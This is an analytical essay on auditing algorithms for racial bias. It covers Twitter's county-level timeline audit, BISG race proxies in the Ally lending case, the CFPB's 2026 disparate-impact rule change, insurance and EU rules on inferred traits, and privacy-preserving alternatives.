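Twitter, now X, audited its home timeline for racial bias without estimating anyone's race. In *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022) assigned tens of millions of American users to the county where they logged in most often. They then tested whether a county's racial make-up, taken from census data, was related to how widely the ranking algorithm showed tweets by users in that county.

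For each user, the researchers divided views in the algorithmic timeline by the number of tweets and the number of followers, after adding one to each to avoid dividing by zero. They called users "amplified" if their result was above the national median, and calculated the share of amplified users in each county over nine days in September 2021.

When Belli and colleagues gave more weight to counties with more users, the share of amplified users was on average 1.5 percentage points lower in counties with 10 points more white residents, and 0.5 points higher in counties with 10 points more Black residents. They describe the second relationship as not significant, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 0.7 points, excludes zero. Both relationships are weak. The share of white residents accounts for about 10% of the variation between counties, and the share of Black residents for less than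 1%.

Differences between counties may not reflect differences between people. In one hypothetical county, 20% of users are Black, and the algorithm amplifies 40% of Black users and 50% of other users. In a second, 60% of users are Black, and the algorithm amplifies 50% of Black users and 60% of other users. Overall, it amplifies 48% of users in the first county and 54% in the second. The county with the larger share of Black users has the higher rate, even though the algorithm amplifies Black users at a lower rate than other users in both counties.

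This could happen if tweets from cities attract more views, for example because more events take place there. Belli and colleagues say they didn't control for urban or rural location. They also used the racial make-up of all residents, which may differ from that of Twitter users. Another 120 counties had no users in the data, and 90 of these were in the half of counties with the larger Black share.

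The denominator is another source of error because it includes followers who have turned off the algorithmic timeline, while the calculation leaves out any tweets they see. If Black and white users' followers turn off that timeline at different rates, the measure will show a difference that the algorithm didn't cause.

Unlike LinkedIn and Airbnb, Twitter released the data for its paper's main analysis. The data contain the share of amplified users for each of 3,099 counties, along with the census figures. Anyone can repeat the regressions, add a control for rural counties or study other racial groups, but only Twitter can check the shares, because calculating them requires individual users' viewing records and locations.

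## Whether to infer protected attributes at all: law and objections

Twitter compared counties instead of estimating anyone's race, so it couldn't tell whether its algorithm treated Black and white users differently. Lenders, insurers and other platforms estimate race and accept the errors. American law leaves room for this because it mostly regulates what a company may ask. European law places much the same restrictions on inferred race as on stated race.

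### What American lenders may ask

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, lists the exceptions in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. Mortgage lenders must ask, so that regulators can monitor them. A car lender may ask as part of a test of its own compliance, but must tell applicants that answering is voluntary. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender may fill in the missing answers, including race, from the applicant's appearance or surname, as long as it has told applicants that it plans to.

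The ban covers questions but doesn't mention calculating a probability from a surname and address that the lender already holds. The CFPB made this calculation itself when it examined lenders.

Even where lenders must ask about race, the answers may be too coarse for some audits. Some lenders to small businesses must record the owners' race. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a May 2026 rule removed the detailed categories within each racial group from these records. The data will no longer separate Vietnamese from Indian American owners, for example.

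### The Ally case

Ally Financial buys car loans from dealers. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), Ally set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on risk, let the dealer add up to 2.5 percentage points, and paid the dealer out of the extra interest. The CFPB and the Justice Department examined more than 800,000 loans that Ally had bought in the year to March 2012. The loan files didn't record race, so the agencies calculated BISG probabilities and used them in their statistical models instead of assigning each borrower a single race.

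| Borrowers | Extra markup compared with similar white borrowers | Borrowers who paid more than the white average, April 2011 to December 2013 | Their average extra interest over the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.29 points | about 100,000 | over $300 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 points | about 125,000 | over $200 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.22 points | about 10,000 | over $200 |

The 235,000 people in the third column include some whom dealers did not overcharge because of their race. Ally bought at least 2.1 million loans in that period. If over 20% of them went to these three groups, as the agencies found, the groups received at least 420,000 loans, and at most 56% of those borrowers paid more than the white average. Markups vary for many reasons, so a large share of any group would pay more than the white average even without discrimination, which makes the gap in average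 markups better evidence of discrimination than this count.

Ally agreed to contribute $80 million to a fund for borrowers and pay an $18 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry* reports that car dealers complained the CFPB was keeping its method secret. In 2014, the CFPB published its code and *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, which explains the method and tests it on mortgage applicants whose race the agency knew. In that test, adding up the applicants' estimated probabilities of being Hispanic overcounted Hispanic applicants by 4%, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026).

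Other research on car loans found that BISG disagreed with demographic data far more than the CFPB had reported, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021). That paper repeats the comparison for about half of all Americans with credit records, using commercial demographic data. But data brokers' profiles contain many mistakes, so a mismatch may come from an error in either source.

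Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not have been enough to determine the size of Ally's gap. If Black borrowers in mostly Black areas paid higher markups than Black borrowers elsewhere, a regression on the probabilities would tend to overstate the gap. The order's findings don't include the figures needed to check this.

The order required Ally to repeat the agencies' analysis every year and to compensate borrowers if a gap reached an agreed size. Ally could stop these analyses if it adopted a plan that ended dealers' discretion over the markup. Such a plan removes a source of disparity without requiring anyone to estimate a borrower's race.

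Congress revoked the CFPB's guidance on car lending in 2018, but the legal theory behind the Ally case stayed in Regulation B until 2026.

### The credit rule of April 2026

That theory is disparate impact, under which a policy that looks neutral can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the company lacks a good enough reason for it. The agencies didn't need to show that Ally intended to discriminate. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026, and added a sentence stating that the credit law does not provide for it.

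The dispute is over the wording of the credit law. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court has read those words to refer to results. The credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB takes to refer only to intent. Opponents answered that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" in the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that congressional reports on the credit law referred to that case. The CFPB replied that such reports can't override the text. By its own count, two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact under the credit law and two had assumed it without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

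Several lenders and trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use proxies to check their own lending. The agency declined because an answer would have needed too much detail for a regulation. The rule therefore neither forbids BISG nor protects a lender that uses it.

A lender still breaks the credit law if it uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race to favour or disadvantage a group. For example, it is illegal for a lender to reject applicants from certain ZIP codes because Black people live there. But if the lender rejects the same ZIP codes because of past defaults, the credit law as the CFPB now reads it doesn't apply, even if this excludes many Black applicants. BISG would show the same disparity in both cases, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as internal messages, to show intent.

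Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under other laws. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the rule, notes that the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this act allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it can't overturn the Court's ruling. For car loans and credit cards, borrowers have to rely on state law, which varies.

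New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association objects to letting challengers rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants. The choice of data can matter more than a proxy's errors. In the Los Angeles mortgage data described earlier, the Hispanic share of applicants was less than half the Hispanic share of the population, so a comparison with the census would show a large gap even if the lender approved every applicant.

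Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. Fair housing groups and SolasAI, which sells software for testing algorithms for bias, filed the first in Washington in May (NFHA, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The first case was still open then, with no reported decision on whether the rule is valid.

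### Insurance testing in Colorado and New York

Some state insurance regulators expect companies to infer race. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms or outside consumer data. The state's 2023 draft testing rule would have life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and addresses with BIFSG. Insurers would have to investigate further if approval rates differed between racial groups by at least five percentage points and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

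Under a fixed limit, the proxy's errors can change whether an insurer passes. If misclassification alone had the same effect as in Xin and colleagues' car insurance data, it would shrink a true seven-point gap in approval rates to 4.5 points, and the insurer would pass. The full effect of the errors in those data would widen a true four-point gap to just over five points, and the insurer would fail.

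New York's Department of Financial Services left insurers more choice in a circular letter of July 2024. It expects them to test for disproportionate effects on any protected group whose members they can identify from their own data or reasonably infer with accepted statistical methods. The department suggests several measures of disparity but sets no single limit. This avoids a misleading threshold for passing, but it also lets an insurer choose the proxy and the measure that make its results look best.

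### European law on inferred traits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other traits, but not gender or age. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data because it could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.

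The deduction in that case was simple, whereas most demographic inference gives only a probability. The rules may still apply. In a 2024 case about medicines ordered online, C-21/23, the Court accepted that an order can reveal health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. A race probability that a company calculates from a surname is therefore likely to count as sensitive data, although neither case concerned a statistical model. It is less clear when the raw records become sensitive. If they did so whenever someone could infer ethnicity from them, most people's Facebook Likes would be sensitive data.

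The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses these sensitive categories, even with the user's consent. After the 2022 ruling, the ban should cover an audience that a platform assembled by inferring ethnicity from Likes. The ban doesn't cover profiling by gender or by an adult's age. The act also forbids showing any ads based on profiling to users who the platform is reasonably certain are minors, but it doesn't oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether they are.

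The EU's AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. In the 2024 version of the Act, the exception applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. An amending regulation extended it in July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The exception, now in Article 4a, also covers providers of other AI systems and companies that use them, so the operator of an ordinary recommender may qualify.

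The European Commission's original proposal would have loosened the standard. EU data protection authorities responded that the changes must not weaken people's rights, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators restored the requirement that the processing be "strictly necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
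- Technical measures limit reuse, and security is state of the art.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

Deletion protects users but makes an audit harder to repeat or check. Outside researchers are usually neither providers nor users of the system they study, so they need another legal basis, such as the GDPR's provisions on research. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July.

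### Objections to inference, and the replies

Supporters of inference point out that a company can treat racial groups differently without recording anyone's race, as Facebook did with Special Ad Audiences. An Ally borrower could see only their own interest rate, so they could not compare it with other borrowers' rates. If nobody estimates race, a disparity persists and the company can truthfully say it has no evidence of one. Supporters also argue that an audit needs only group totals, so the inferences need not stay linked to individuals.

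#### Consent

Someone who gives a lender their name and address to get a loan has no reason to expect the lender to infer their race. Many people think it should be up to them whether to disclose their race, and even more so their sexual orientation. Publishing only totals doesn't fully answer this objection, because the company still has to process each person's data to produce them.

The best argument against letting people refuse to have their attributes inferred is that refusals would bias the audit. People who refuse because they distrust a company may be the ones it treats worst, so an audit of everyone else could make the company look fairer than it is. This is a good reason to audit without asking each person first, provided that no decision about them depends on the inferred attribute. It doesn't justify secrecy, because a company can tell its customers about the audit without making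 it less accurate. Offering an opt-out would introduce some bias, but the company could report how many people used it.

#### Imposed categories

BISG uses the census's racial groups, and most gender-inference tools have only two categories. Assigning people to a category they reject can harm them, whatever the company does with the result. Defenders of inference reply that discrimination often depends on how other people categorize someone, as when Airbnb hosts judge guests by their appearance. Auditors can also use probabilities instead of labelling any particular person as Black or white.

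This reply works for perceived race but fails for people whose category is missing from the labels. With binary gender labels, an audit counts non-binary people's outcomes as those of women or men and can't detect that a service treats them worse, so the auditor has to ask people their gender.

#### Reuse for targeting

A model that infers race for an audit can also be used to target ads by race. Fabris and colleagues answer this objection by using methods that estimate totals well but identify individuals badly. The objection has less force for BISG because anyone with a list of names and addresses can already make the same estimates, so banning BISG audits would do little to stop anyone from targeting people by race.

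The objection is stronger for behavioural data. Only Meta has its users' behavioural vectors, so training a model to infer race from them would give it an ability that outsiders lack. An auditor who has a choice should therefore prefer a public proxy with known errors, even if the platform's own data would classify individuals more accurately.

The law affects the risk of reuse. The EU bars platforms from targeting ads by inferred race. In the United States, the CFPB's new rule narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, decisions about where to advertise no longer count as discouragement by themselves. NCLC expects lenders to use the change to exclude protected groups from online credit advertising, though it adds that housing, civil rights and state laws may still apply. If lenders do this, they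 would have a commercial reason to infer race, while their legal reason to use it in audits has weakened.

#### Errors that fall on the people an audit should protect

BISG misses many Black people in wealthy areas and many Asian women married to men of another race, and its errors can hide a disparity. An audit that wrongly finds no problem may be worse than no audit, because a company can cite it in its defence. Defenders of inference usually reply that auditors can measure a proxy's error rates, then either correct for them or report a range for the true gap. This works only if the error rates come from people similar to those being audited and the auditor knows how the errors relate to the outcome. Unless both conditions have been checked, a small estimated gap shouldn't count as evidence of fairness.

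Wrong labels do more harm to individuals when a company also acts on them, as in Ghosh and colleagues' re-ranked lists. This is a good reason to allow inferred labels in measurement but keep them out of decisions about individuals. Compensation falls in between, because an $80 million fund has to go to particular borrowers, and a 60% probability that someone belongs to a protected group doesn't settle whether they should get a cheque.

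#### Pressure to balance results by race

The CFPB raises a different objection, to the liability that gives companies a reason to measure disparities. It fears that lenders who must avoid disparities will take applicants' race into account to even out the results, which could itself be illegal discrimination. A lender might lower its credit standards for only one group.

Opponents of the rule replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders doing this, and that approving one applicant usually doesn't mean rejecting another. A lender that finds a gap can also change a policy for everyone, as Ally could have done by ending dealers' discretion. The lender then needs race data to find the gap, but not to set anyone's interest rate. The CFPB's concern is more serious when the remedy uses race, as with hiring algorithms that reserve places for each group. That is a reason to restrict such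 remedies, but a weak reason not to measure disparities.

### Alternatives and what they cost

#### Voluntary self-report

Asking people avoids both guessing and imposing a label, if the form offers enough options. But few may answer, as at LinkedIn, where 6% did. On a large platform, that is enough people for a precise estimate, but the estimate may be biased.

Suppose that 6% of a million users answer the survey, 12% of those who answer are Black, and the platform approves about half of all requests. The margin of error for the gap in approval rates between Black and other users would be about plus or minus 1.2 points. If the gap is 4 points among those who answered and 10 points among those who didn't, the survey estimate will be about 4 points, while the gap for all users is 9.6. A larger survey with the same kind of respondents would have a smaller margin of error, but its estimate would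 be no closer to 9.6.

The answers can also serve as the labelled subset in Elzayn and colleagues' method, though here too the people who answered may differ from everyone else.

#### Trusted third parties

A company can have an outside organisation handle the race data without ever seeing the company's commercial records, as Airbnb does. This makes the race labels harder to reuse, because the people who design products or sell ads don't have them. But the outside organisation becomes a target for hackers, and users have to trust an organisation they didn't choose. It may also depend on money from the company it checks, as Guidehouse does with Meta.

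A third party doesn't make the labels more accurate unless it has better information. If it holds self-reports or an official register, it can use those records instead of inference, but only for the people they cover. If it infers the labels from names and photographs, the errors and imposed categories remain.

#### Encrypted linkage

Encryption like LinkedIn's lets two parties combine race data and outcomes without either seeing both for an identifiable person. This addresses much of the concern about reuse, but the software is complex and outsiders can't inspect the audit trail. Someone who suspects an error can't look up the records that caused it.

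Encryption would keep users' data private, but the records would still have to match. Experian failed to match a larger share of Hispanic voters than of white voters. If a linked audit had the same problem, it would lose a larger share of Hispanic users, and those it lost might be poorer or have moved more often than those it kept.

#### Statistics computed on people's own devices

In this design, a user enters their race on their own phone, and the phone sends the company a deliberately unreliable answer. The idea comes from randomised response, a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. When the company asks whether the user belongs to group A, the phone gives the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. No single answer reveals much, but the company can correct the total:

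true share = (reported share − 0.25) / 0.5

If 31% of the phones' responses are "yes", about 12% of the users belong to group A. The company can work out each group's approval rate by making this estimate separately for the people it approved and the people it rejected.

The formula is the same kind of correction that auditors use for a proxy, but the errors here are much easier to handle because the phone produces them at a known rate, regardless of the user's neighbourhood, income or outcome. A company using BISG has to assume or find out how often its errors occur and whether they depend on those factors.

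The method needs a larger sample. For a group that makes up 12% of users, the company would need about eight times as many people to estimate the group's share as precisely as it could with true answers. Repeated questions can also reveal an individual's answer unless the phone gives the same false answer each time. And the method can't include people who never enter their race. If the phone guessed it from their behaviour instead, the data would stay private but would again contain inference errors.

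All four alternatives require the company to cooperate, and most also need users to volunteer information. If the company refuses, an outside auditor can still recruit volunteers or use public registers that record race, but often has only names and addresses to work with. A ban on inferring race would therefore restrict outside auditors more than the companies they examine.
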